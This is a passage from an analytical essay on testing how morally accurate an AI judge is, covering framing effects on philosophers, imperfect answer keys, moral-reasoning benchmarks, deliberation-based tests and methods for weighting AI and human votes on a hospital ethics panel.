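Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates for a panel because they study moral questions for a living, but irrelevant details can influence them about as much as they influence other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of hypothetical cases shifted philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. If training made philosophers more reliable, the order should have affected their verdicts less.

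Perhaps the philosophers whose judgments changed with the order of the cases weren't experts on those particular cases, had no settled opinion about them, or answered too fast. To test these explanations, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: flipping a switch to divert it towards one person, and pushing or dropping a person into its path.

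Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected than other philosophers. Half the participants had instructions to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect either. (The order of the cases no longer changed which principles philosophers endorsed, so that part of the earlier result may not be reliable.)

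Each specialist saw the cases in a randomly chosen order, so the gap implies a minimum error rate, as it did for the two asylum judges. If there is a right answer about whether the two acts are equally bad, the specialists were wrong at least 15% of the time on average. With only 99 specialists, the true figure could be much lower or higher. Majority votes in the two groups would also have given opposite answers. A tester should therefore show each panellist the cases in a different random order.

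Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a plan that would certainly save some of the people in a disaster and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% did when the same options described how many would die. The corresponding shares among the other academics were 43% and 83%.

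One defence is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe plan look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have had the same influence on answers to the next scenario, which used the opposite wording. Instead, those answers moved towards the ones participants had just given.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The framing of the choice between the safe plan and the gamble again swayed both groups. Only laypeople were clearly influenced by whether a question mentioned the five swimmers an act would save or the fisherman it would kill. Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a real advantage for philosophers. The evidence for it is thin, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if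 the groups don't really differ. Across all five scenarios, the difference between the groups was not significant.

According to Tobia and colleagues, a defence of philosophers' expertise has to show that their intuitions differ from other people's and are better. Horvath and Wiegmann found that philosophers' verdicts were fairly close to other people's, and that the gap was far smaller than the gap between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics. They conclude that experiments might at best show that philosophers resist particular biases in particular circumstances.

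All this counts against giving philosophers' quick verdicts extra authority. It is weaker evidence about a panel, because participants in the reflection group typically spent about a minute and a half on their first boxcar case, and nobody challenged their reasons. Rawls would have excluded the cases anyway, because he accepted only verdicts on real conflicts of interest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention earlier findings that philosophers do well on mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students are good at evaluating arguments. These findings are a reason to include some philosophers in the discussion, where they can expose bad arguments, without giving them more votes.

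Bourget and Chalmers repeated their survey of philosophers in 2020, with 1,785 participants. Their results suggest how few contested questions a panel of philosophers could settle:

| Question | Most common answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months of pregnancy | Permissible | 82% |
| The death penalty | Impermissible | 75% |
| Diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | Divert it | 63% |
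| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five | Don't push him | 56% |
| Eating meat and other animal products | Permissible | 48% |

Requiring 80% agreement would keep only the abortion question. Every judge who thinks early abortion is wrong would then lose points, and many people would reject the answer key for that reason. More time to think might not produce much more agreement. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points.

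But the participants didn't work as a panel, and the survey's format may have exaggerated their disagreement or hidden some of it. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that the answer options often overlapped and didn't cover every view. Nearly a quarter of respondents to the question about diverting the trolley chose neither of the main options.

### What an imperfect key does to the scores

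Suppose a panel's key is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, and an AI that errs independently of the panel is right on 90%. They agree on

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%

of questions. A second AI that simply copies the panel agrees with it on 100%. Its real accuracy is 85%, but the key ranks it far above the better judge. Taken at face value, a score of 100% would also give the copy an unlimited log-odds weight.

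If the tester knows the key's accuracy k, and a judge's errors are independent of the panel's, she can work backwards from the rate of agreement a to the judge's accuracy p:

p = (a + k − 1) / (2k − 1)

For the better AI this gives (0.78 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, or 90%, which is correct. For judges whose errors aren't independent of the panel's, it goes wrong:

| Judge | Real accuracy | Agreement with the key | Corrected estimate |
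|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Copies the panel | 85% | 100% | 121% |
| Repeats 12 of the panel's 15 errors per 100 questions and makes 15 others | 73% | 82% | 96% |
| Makes none of the panel's errors but 10 others | 90% | 75% | 86% |

We can detect the copy from an impossible estimate such as 121%, but we can't detect the problem with the judge whose accuracy is 73%, because its corrected estimate of 96% looks like an excellent result. The correction makes this judge's score misleading because it treats every agreement beyond a certain rate as evidence of accuracy, when many of the agreements are shared mistakes. The judge in the last row avoids all the panel's mistakes and gets a lower score as a result. AI models learn from the writing of people much like the panellists, including philosophers, so they could easily resemble the judge with 73% accuracy.

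If a judge agrees with this key 78% of the time, a tester who assumes nothing about shared errors can conclude only that the judge's accuracy is between 63% and 93%.

The correction also depends heavily on k, which the tester has no direct way to measure. If she thinks the key is 80% accurate, the better AI's estimate rises to 97%, and if she thinks it is 90% accurate, the estimate falls to 85%. A separate panel that never meets the first can help. Two equally accurate panels that err independently would agree on k² + (1 − k)² of the questions, which is 74.5% when k is 85%. The tester can reverse this calculation:

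k = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

where a is now how often the two panels agree. But if both panels come from the same society and share its blind spots, they will agree more often, and k will come out too high. The check is more useful when the panels disagree, because it then proves that at least one key contains errors.

### Why physicists can correct their key

Experts in other fields also make mistakes, but they often have a way to find them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists had supplied the answers, and the researchers converted them to numbers that would be hard to guess. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 98% of the problems. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems did not specify a convention, so they revised the answer key to allow for the different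 choices the agents had made.

In physics, if an agent's answer differs from a specialist's, physicists can redo the calculation using rules that everyone accepts. If the AI and the panel disagree about the doctor's lie, the panellists can read the AI's reasons and think again, but they have no calculation to redo. If they then adopt the AI's view, they may have corrected a mistake or made a new one.

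Reopening only the disagreements would also inflate the AI's score. In the example above, the panel and the better AI disagree on 22 questions out of 100. If the panel settled each of those again by flipping a coin, it would switch to the AI's answer on about 11 of them. The AI's score would rise from 78% to about 89%, although the panel had learned nothing new. A tester who allows appeals should therefore also reopen some questions on which the AI and the panel agreed, and should give the panel arguments for both answers without revealing which one the AI chose.

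### Scoring the reasons instead of the verdict

*MOREBENCH* (2025) avoids the need for an agreed verdict by having experts decide what good reasoning about each case should contain. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. For the doctor's lie, one criterion might be whether a response mentions that the patient asked a direct question. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. An AI model then checks which criteria a response meets.

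To test whether the criteria favoured one conclusion, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the criteria are fair, but it also means the score can't show which verdict is right. An AI and a nurse could reach opposite conclusions about the doctor's lie and both score very highly.

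Such scores could still help a hospital decide whether an AI reasons well enough to join a panel. On this benchmark, the 2025 models avoided harmful advice more reliably than they explained how to balance competing considerations. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting satisfied 85% of the criteria about harm and 52% of those about balancing. The moral scores were almost unrelated to the models' scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, so a tester can't assume that an AI that does well on those tests will also reason well about ethics.

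However, the scores partly measure how much a model writes. In several families of models, a smaller model outscored the largest one. The researchers suspect this is because small models spell out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. The pattern partly reversed when the researchers corrected for length. The criteria are also less independent than they could be, because the second expert reviewed each set by editing the first expert's list. If two experts wrote separate lists before seeing each other's, the tester could measure how much they agree about what matters.

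Judges can only discuss considerations they have noticed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers on skills including finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them and recognising when more information is needed. The models generally beat the non-experts on standard short cases. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them.

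To make the panel's key cover this skill, the tester should give panellists the full medical record instead of a summary, and have each list what matters before they discuss the case.

### Questions that nearly everyone can answer

Testers can make a key more reliable by using questions on which almost everybody agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Rawls preferred moderately difficult cases from ordinary life, since people have had a chance to think about them. An AI that gets the near-unanimous questions wrong is a poor moral judge, so they are a useful screen, but passing shows much less. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that researchers could make order effects almost disappear by choosing sufficiently clear cases. They could make a judge look accurate in the same way.

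Published cases raise a further problem, because a model may have seen them, or people's reactions to them, in its training data. Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 published scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few letters or words in each so that the meaning changed. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". They then collected ratings from 374 people and four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical):

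| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. When the wording changed, the average person's rating moved by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. A good judge has to respond to this rewording, unlike the changes in a consistency test, which it should ignore. A test that rewarded only stable verdicts would therefore give GPT-4o-mini a very high score despite its weak response to the rewording.

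Some of the new sentences were bizarre (in one, a man prevents his wife from "leaving earth"), and people disagreed about many of them, so part of the fall may be due to a less certain answer key. All four models are also old, and newer ones may handle such changes easily. But the experiment shows that agreement on familiar cases can come from familiar wording. A tester can guard against this by writing new cases in pairs that differ by a small edit, one that the panel agrees should change the verdict.

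Models may also agree with people for different reasons. In experiments in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), extra details in ambiguous dilemmas made people more willing to break a rule, though details about consequences had less effect than others. The paper concludes that language models give more weight to explicit practical justifications and less to the emotional cues that influence people. Nobody would notice this difference when both favor the same answer, as they usually do in clear cases, but they often conflict in hard cases.

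The panel's records can provide a better guide to hard questions, because they show which questions divided the panel at first but reached near-agreement after discussion. Suppose the AI matches the key on 97 of 100 questions that the panel agreed on from the start, but on only 33 of 50 (66%) that the panel settled later. The 66% is a better guide than the 97% to how the AI will do on contested cases. It may still be too high, because the questions that stay divided are probably harder still, and some of the late agreement may come from panellists who gave in without being persuaded.

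### Testing whether people move towards the AI's verdicts

If the target is what a community would believe after reflection, a tester can check whether an AI anticipates it. She records the AI's verdicts on a set of moral questions and seals them. A random sample of residents then answers the same questions privately, hears the facts and the arguments on each side, discusses them for a day or longer without any AI, and answers privately again. If opinion moves towards the AI's recorded verdicts, the AI has anticipated something about the community's considered view.

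In the earlier example, 62% of the town at first called the doctor's lie permissible, and 45% did after a day of discussion. The AI had called it impermissible, so opinion moved 17 points towards its answer. A single question is weak evidence. The most informative questions are those on which the AI disagrees with the majority's first answer, because many majorities survive discussion and an AI can match most of the final verdicts just by siding with popular opinion. Suppose the AI starts in the minority on 40 questions, and opinion moves towards its answer on 28 of them. If opinion were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

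Random changes of mind can produce the same pattern, however. If 14% of the people on each side of the doctor's case reversed their verdicts at random, support for the lie would fall from 62% to about 59%, because more people start on the majority side. The tester therefore needs a control group of residents who answer twice but don't deliberate. If support falls by three points in the control group and by 17 in the deliberating group, deliberation accounts for about 14 points.

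People should take the test too. If the nurse and the chaplain also record their verdicts in advance, the tester can compare how well they and the AI predict the town's considered view. Without that comparison, she might credit the AI with special insight when most thoughtful people have the same insight.

A moral realist should give the result less weight than someone trying to measure considered opinion. *The independence of medical ethics* objects that a judgment may survive reflection without being enlightened, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to believe. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls's reliance on consensus but allows that different societies may hold conflicting but equally valid sets of judgments. Repeating the test in several towns or countries would show whether people move towards the AI everywhere or only where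 most of its training text comes from. If they do so everywhere, the realist has somewhat better evidence, although every community could still share a blind spot with the AI.

The test only works if the AI has no part in the deliberation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If residents discussed the doctor's lie with the AI and then adopted its verdict, its skill at arguing might have persuaded them, even if the verdict was mistaken. (This skill could also affect readers' ratings of AI moral advice, which a later section covers.) People should therefore write the briefing materials and lead the discussions. A deliberation that lasts several weeks is harder to protect because participants can ask a chatbot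 at home, so the tester should at least ask whether they did.

She could also measure the AI's persuasive power directly by having it argue for its own verdict with one extra group and for the opposite verdict with another. If both groups move about equally far towards the verdict the AI argues for, people's agreement with an AI after talking to it is no evidence that its verdict was right.

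## Setting weights from uncertain estimates

Suppose a tester has tried all these methods on the panel of one AI and three people, and can say only that the AI is between 75% and 92% accurate. Its log-odds weight could then be from 1.10 to 2.44. The three people have a combined weight of 2.10, so the tester can't tell whether the AI should overrule them when they all disagree with it. She still has to choose weights, but she may be able to do that without a narrower range.

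### Where the verdict changes

The AI should overrule three united people only if its odds of being right exceed their combined odds. With accuracies of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, those are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 8.17 to 1

which corresponds to an accuracy of 8.17/9.17, the 89.1% threshold from earlier sections. The same calculation for the other ways the panel can split gives the AI's power at each level of accuracy:

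| AI's accuracy | When the AI's side wins |
|---|---|
| 60% to 78.4% | When the first or second person agrees with it |
| 78.4% to 89.1% | When anyone agrees with it |
| Above 89.1% | Always |

An AI that is 79% accurate and one that is 88% accurate should therefore get the same treatment in every case, so a study to tell them apart isn't worth paying for. The range from 75% to 92% covers all three rows. But if all three people oppose the AI, as they did over the terminal diagnosis, only the 89.1% threshold matters.

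That threshold depends on the people's accuracies, which are also estimates. It falls to 80.8% if each person is five points less accurate than the tester thinks, and rises to 94.4% if each is five points more accurate. If the three were each 70% accurate but always voted alike, they would count as one judge, and the AI would need only 70%.

### Averaging accuracies instead of weights

Suppose the tester thinks the AI is equally likely to be 95% or 65% accurate. Its chance of being right on the next question is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 80%, which gives a weight of 1.39. Averaging the weights for the two possibilities, 2.94 and 0.62, would give 1.78. This is too high because the weight rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, so the optimistic possibility counts for too much.

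The difference can change a verdict. If the third person is away and the other two oppose the AI, their combined weight is 1.69, so an AI with a weight of 1.78 would overrule them even though there is only a 42% chance that it is right.

If every accuracy between 75% and 92% is equally likely, the AI's mean accuracy is 83.5% and its weight is 1.62. The three people outweigh it, and their answer has a 62% chance of being right. The AI would outweigh them only if the tester had good reason to favour the top of the range. If the only possible accuracies were 75% and 92%, she would have to be at least 83% sure of the higher one.

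Berend and Kontorovich prove that a weight of this kind is the best choice when the tester starts with a probability for each possible accuracy and then scores some of the judge's answers. If she starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and k of m answers are correct, the weight is

ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

A judge who gets nine out of ten right has a weight of 1.61, compared with 2.20 if the tester uses the observed 90% directly. A judge who gets ten out of ten has a weight of 2.40 instead of infinity, which is still enough to overrule the three people after only ten questions. Someone who thinks such accurate moral judges are rare should start with a more sceptical estimate. If she counts that estimate as ten earlier answers, seven of them right, a perfect score on the next ten gives a weight of 1.73.

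In simulations with five judges whose accuracies varied at random, weights of this kind did best at every sample size. Log-odds weights computed directly from the scores needed about 60 questions per judge to beat the cruder rule of subtracting one half from each judge's score. For moral judges, the number of correct answers is itself an estimate, so 60 questions wouldn't be enough.

### When equal weights do as well

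Economists have long known that a simple average of several forecasts often beats a combination with carefully estimated weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews, is that the best possible weights would improve the forecast only a little, and errors in estimating them worsen it by more.

The same thing can happen with moral judges. Three independent judges who are each 75% accurate are right 84% of the time by majority vote. Suppose a short test estimates their accuracies at 88%, 70% and 62%. Their weights become 1.99, 0.85 and 0.49, so the first judge outweighs the other two combined and decides every case. The panel's accuracy falls to 75%.

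Equal weights do worse when the judges really differ and there is enough data to show it. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested this on AI models that rated news summaries and other texts. The paper's method, also called AGORA, gives each model one sensitivity number, which measures how sharply its ratings respond to quality, along with cut-offs for how it uses the rating scale. It pulls the influence of uninformative judges towards zero and limits extreme values. The results for summaries show how closely the combined ratings matched the order in which human experts ranked them, with 1 as a perfect match:

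| Judges and summaries | Equal weights | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen models, 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| The same five, 50 summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Random groups of five, 50 summaries | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |

Dawid and Skene's model clearly beat equal weights with 1,600 summaries, but with 50 it lost nearly all of that advantage, and for random groups it did worse than equal weights. On a five-point scale it needs a table of 25 numbers for each judge, and 50 summaries leave most of the cells nearly empty. AGORA needs only five numbers per judge, but even it barely improved on equal weights (0.577 compared with 0.572) when Ahn pooled all 14 available models, because those models agreed with one another more evenly.

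Ahn suggests checking how unevenly judges agree before weighting them. The tester finds each judge's average correlation with the others, then divides the spread of these averages by their mean. The larger the result, the more AGORA tended to gain over equal weights. A hospital could use this check for moral verdicts because it needs no answer key, but it doesn't identify the better judges. In the panel of two AIs with shared errors and two more accurate people, the AIs' average correlation with the others is 0.46 and the people's is 0.28, so weighting by agreement would favour the less accurate AIs.

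Estimated weights also beat equal weights in a study of pooled forecasts. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for the probability of events on a prediction market. He fitted two weighting methods, a neural network and a simpler weighted formula, to 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The simple average scored 0.313, the neural network 0.264 and the formula 0.241.

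Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the simple average and only slightly worse than the best weights. The weighted formula beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from much better scores on some of them. Its weights were barely related to each model's accuracy. They tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48), although 15 models are too few to be sure of this.

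The case for learned weights is stronger with more data. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of weaker models from groups with over 1,000 shared questions each, and used half of the questions to learn the weights. The pair matched or beat the best model in its group 28.1% of the time with learned weights and 6.2% of the time with a simple average. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* reports that equal weights often do almost as well as fitted ones when there are no more than about 200 cases and the best weights are similar.

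Small samples don't always favour equal weights. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that weighting AI judges helped most when there were few judges or comparisons. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that the puzzle arises partly because the usual tests are too weak to detect the benefit of better weights.

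Ahn could check whether the weights had helped by scoring the combined ratings against human ratings, and Douven could check by scoring the forecasts against events. A hospital that weights moral judges has no such check, so it should require stronger evidence that its judges differ before it departs from equal weights.

### Adjusting the estimates

A tester should estimate accuracy separately for each kind of question, since an AI can beat a nurse on clear cases and lose to her on contested ones. But dividing the questions leaves fewer of each kind. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, dealt with this by blending two sets of weights, one for all questions and one for questions from the same source. The share given to the second set was

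n / (n + 50)

where n is the number of questions from that source whose outcomes were known. Until they had 150 outcomes in total, they ignored the language models and kept the existing forecast from a market, crowd or statistical model. Separate weights reduced the error by about 1.5% compared with one set for everything.

Suppose the panel's AI seems 90% accurate overall, but only 70% accurate on 20 questions about what to tell patients. These estimates give weights of 2.20 and 0.85. The second weight makes up 20/70, or 29%, of the blend, so the blended weight is 1.81, and the three people can overrule the AI on the terminal diagnosis.

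Closely related models should count as fewer votes. Suppose the hospital adds two more AIs, all three are 80% accurate, and all three say "permissible". Counted separately, their combined weight is 4.16, which easily beats the three people. But if their errors are as strongly correlated as those of the three strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, they are equivalent to about 1.41 independent judges. Multiplying each AI's weight of 1.39 by 1.41 gives a combined weight of 1.96, and the people win. This correction is rough but much better than none, and it may matter more than refining the individual weights. In Kohli's tests, neither weighting by accuracy nor Dawid and Skene's model recovered more than 11% of the accuracy that the panels had lost through shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

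When the tester has scored the judges on few questions, she should also move their weights closer together. She can use the same formula, with n as the number of scored questions. If the AI's accuracy is 90%, the four judges' average weight is 1.07. With 50 scored questions, each judge's weight moves halfway to that average, which gives the AI a weight of 1.64 and the three people a combined weight of 2.66. The AI would overrule them only after about 1,100 scored questions. It needs so many because an accuracy of 90% is barely above the threshold for overruling them, so even a slight adjustment reverses the result.

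The 50 in the formula is a choice, so a hospital should fix it before its main evaluation, as Tiwari and colleagues did. Otherwise, it could pick whichever number lets its preferred judge win. A tester who has already used mean accuracies that start from the panel's average shouldn't also apply this adjustment, because that would correct twice for the same uncertainty.

Finally, she should repeat the calculation for each target and each method and report whether the verdict changes. She shouldn't average across targets, because accuracy on each one measures something different. For the AI that matched a town's present opinion on 70% of questions and its considered opinion on 85%, the average of 77.5% wouldn't measure its accuracy on either target. The weights of both the people and the AI may change with the target, but if the three people's weights still add up to more than the AI's in every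 calculation, the hospital doesn't have to choose a target in this case.

### When the methods disagree

Different methods can put the same judges in different orders. In this invented example, each judge comes first by one method:

| Judge | Highest accuracy consistent with its reversals | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Match with expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 98% (first) | 84% (second) | 76% (third) |
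| Nurse | 92% (third) | 88% (first) | 80% (second) |
| Chaplain | 95% (second) | 74% (third) | 88% (first) |

Averaging the three columns would be wrong because they measure different things. The first contains only upper limits, so it can justify lowering a judge's weight but never raising it. If the AI does well by agreement but badly against the experts, it may be making the same mistakes as the nurse, or the experts may have a blind spot.

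The tester may not have to choose between the two sets of weights. The weights from agreement are 1.66, 1.99 and 1.05, and those from the expert panel are 1.15, 1.39 and 1.99. No judge outweighs the other two combined in either set, so the majority wins every time. She can report that both methods lead to the same verdicts, even though they give the highest weight to different judges.

Different methods of estimating reliability may also agree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI judges on questions with known answers and found that the more accurate ones reversed their verdicts less often when the options swapped places (correlation −0.957). The comparison used only one dataset, and the judges differed greatly in ability. Among strong models of similar ability, consistency may be a much poorer guide to accuracy.

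In some cases the verdict depends on the method. Suppose the hospital's two AIs say "permissible" and the two people say "impermissible". The chance that the act is permissible is 13% if the AIs share errors, but 99.8% if the people do. The tester should average these two probabilities, weighted by how likely she finds each explanation. She should not average each judge's accuracy separately, because the AIs are good judges only if the people are poor ones. If she finds the two explanations equally likely, the chance that the act is permissible is 57%. "Impermissible" becomes the more likely verdict once she is more than 58% sure that the AIs share errors.

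A result this close should go to the hospital as an open question, along with the evidence that would settle it, such as how often the two AIs fail together on trusted cases. Berend and Kontorovich describe a similar rule for uncertain accuracies: the decision-maker doesn't decide, or uses a more cautious method, when the judges' records contain too little data. For a panel, that could mean further discussion. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that when experts' values differ widely, it may be better to report their views separately than to combine them.

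### Equal votes, caps and letting one judge decide

A hospital that doesn't trust its estimates could give every judge one vote, or it could use the estimated weights but cap the AI's so that it can never outweigh all the people together. Some methods already limit weights for technical reasons. Rozza and colleagues, for instance, cap estimated accuracy at 98% to keep the weight finite. On yes-or-no questions, that still allows a weight of 3.89, more than the three people's combined 2.10. For the three people on this panel to outvote the AI whenever they agree, its weight has to be capped just below 2.10.

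With such a cap, an AI that would otherwise decide every case needs the support of at least one person. If all four judges err independently, and a coin settles ties under equal votes, the panel is right this often:

| AI's real accuracy | AI decides alone | Capped weight | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 97% | 97% | 94% | 84% |

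The cap is the best of the three options when the AI's accuracy is between 67% and 89%. Compared with letting the AI decide alone, it gains ten points if the AI is much worse than people thought and loses three points if the AI is excellent. The cap is therefore worthwhile protection for a hospital whose estimate of the AI's accuracy runs from 75% to 92%.

Equal votes lose more accuracy when the AI is good, but they are easier to justify to the panel. *Collaborative learning framework for online stakeholder engagement* notes that unequal weights may be ethically and politically unacceptable in groups that include both patients and clinicians, and that each person's competence is often hard to identify in advance. These objections are stronger for moral questions, because an outvoted patient has no answer key to check the result against.

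Giving each judge one vote isn't neutral when some of the judges are software. A hospital could add ten copies of the same AI and outvote everyone, so it would first have to decide what counts as a separate judge. Equal votes can also make a group's decisions worse. *Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias", a tendency of small groups to give every opinion the same weight, which lowers their accuracy when some members are much less competent.

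When one source is far better than the rest, giving the others even modest weight can make the combined estimate worse. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four language models had a Brier score of 0.219, and a prediction market had 0.176. Giving the models half the weight produced a score of 0.189, and giving them a fifth produced 0.179, so the market did best alone. But weaker judges can improve the estimate if they make different mistakes. In Tiwari and colleagues' data, the best language model's error was 25% higher than that of the outside forecasts, yet adding the models with learned weights reduced error by 3.35% compared with the outside forecasts alone.

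The most serious objection to a cap is that it protects a united majority even when the majority is wrong. If the AI really is 97% accurate, it will be right in about 80% of the cases in which all three people oppose it, but the cap makes it lose all of those cases. An AI that judged slavery wrong while everyone else on the panel accepted it would always be outvoted. The hospital can prevent some of these errors by requiring the people to read the AI's reasons and vote again whenever the cap changes the result. The AI then needs to persuade only one of them, although it might do so even when it is wrong.

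## Judging a claim that an AI is more morally accurate than people

Many hospitals won't test an AI themselves and will have to rely on published work. For example, Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* presents research, co-written by a member of the university's staff, on how well language models detect moral content in text. An administrator who read only the headline might give an AI more weight on the hospital's ethics panel. To judge whether that would be justified, she needs to know what the researchers compared and what result would have counted against the AI.

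### What the claim has to specify

The claim "AI is more morally accurate than people" is too vague to test, because almost any result could fit it. To make it testable, a tester needs to specify the AI, the people, the questions, the target and the method for finding it. The tester also needs to state what they assume about shared errors, how large the AI's lead must be, and what result would show the claim is false.

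A claim that an AI is more morally accurate than people should specify the model's version, its instructions and the format of the options, or else average over several formats. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They think this sensitivity undermines earlier conclusions about how models judge moral questions.

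Whether an AI is more accurate than people can depend on whether it is compared with individuals or with a group. Suppose nine people are each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and err independently. An AI that is right on 85% is more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their majority verdict, which is right on 95%. A hospital that already decides by committee should compare the AI with the committee's verdict, because that is what the AI might replace or overrule.

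The source of the questions matters just as much. The AI in an earlier example beat the nurse on mostly clear cases and lost to her on mostly contested ones. Testers who pick the questions after seeing the answers can produce either result, so they should say in advance where the questions will come from. They should also say how large a lead would support the claim and what result would refute it. Otherwise, they could later publicize a lead of two cases in 400 as a victory.

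### Five claims that sound alike

Most published findings support one of the first four claims in this table, and readers then take them as support for the fifth:

| Claim about the AI | What the tester counts | How a less accurate judge could win |
|---|---|---|
| It is more consistent | Reversals between questions with the same answer | By always answering "impermissible" |
| It is closer to experts | Matches with a reference panel | By repeating the panel's mistakes |
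| It is closer to people's reflective views | Matches with what people think after discussion | By sharing the community's blind spots |
| Readers prefer it | Readers' choices between two answers | By writing better |
| It is correct more often | Matches with the target | It couldn't, but the tester needs the answer key |

If moral accuracy means matching what a community would hold after reflection, then an AI that is closer to people's reflective views is more accurate by definition. A moral realist would treat that closeness only as evidence that the AI is more accurate.

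Even if an AI is more consistent than people, that is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. When an edit changed only the style, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit made the claim go further, so that the verdict should have changed, they changed it only 31.9% of the time. A tester who tried only style edits would have thought these judges excellent. We don't know whether the figures would be similar for moral questions, but a tester can measure both rates for those too.

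Some models also fail the ordinary consistency test. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which language models favoured inaction over action and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical.

A sixth idea, that an AI is worse because it differs from people, is the same mistake in reverse. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Among each company's models, the larger and more capable ones gave answers further from the Americans' answers. This could mean either that models judge worse as they grow or that they make fewer of the mistakes common among people.

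People and an AI could easily disagree about who should get a kidney, for example, without anyone knowing who is wrong. Suppose that, when choosing between two patients, people pick the younger one in 65 of 100 cases and an AI does so in 90. The AI may be the better judge if expected years of life should decide, but a much worse one if time on the waiting list should. If every case has a right answer and the AI's verdict differs from the majority's in 30 of the 100, the AI could be up to 30 percentage points more or less accurate than the majority.

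If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, picking the younger one isn't a mistake, although always breaking ties that way might be an unfair policy. The tester needs a standard to call the difference between the AI and people an error, such as the public's considered view of how to allocate kidneys, and evidence that the AI departs from it more often than people do.

### Noticing moral content in text

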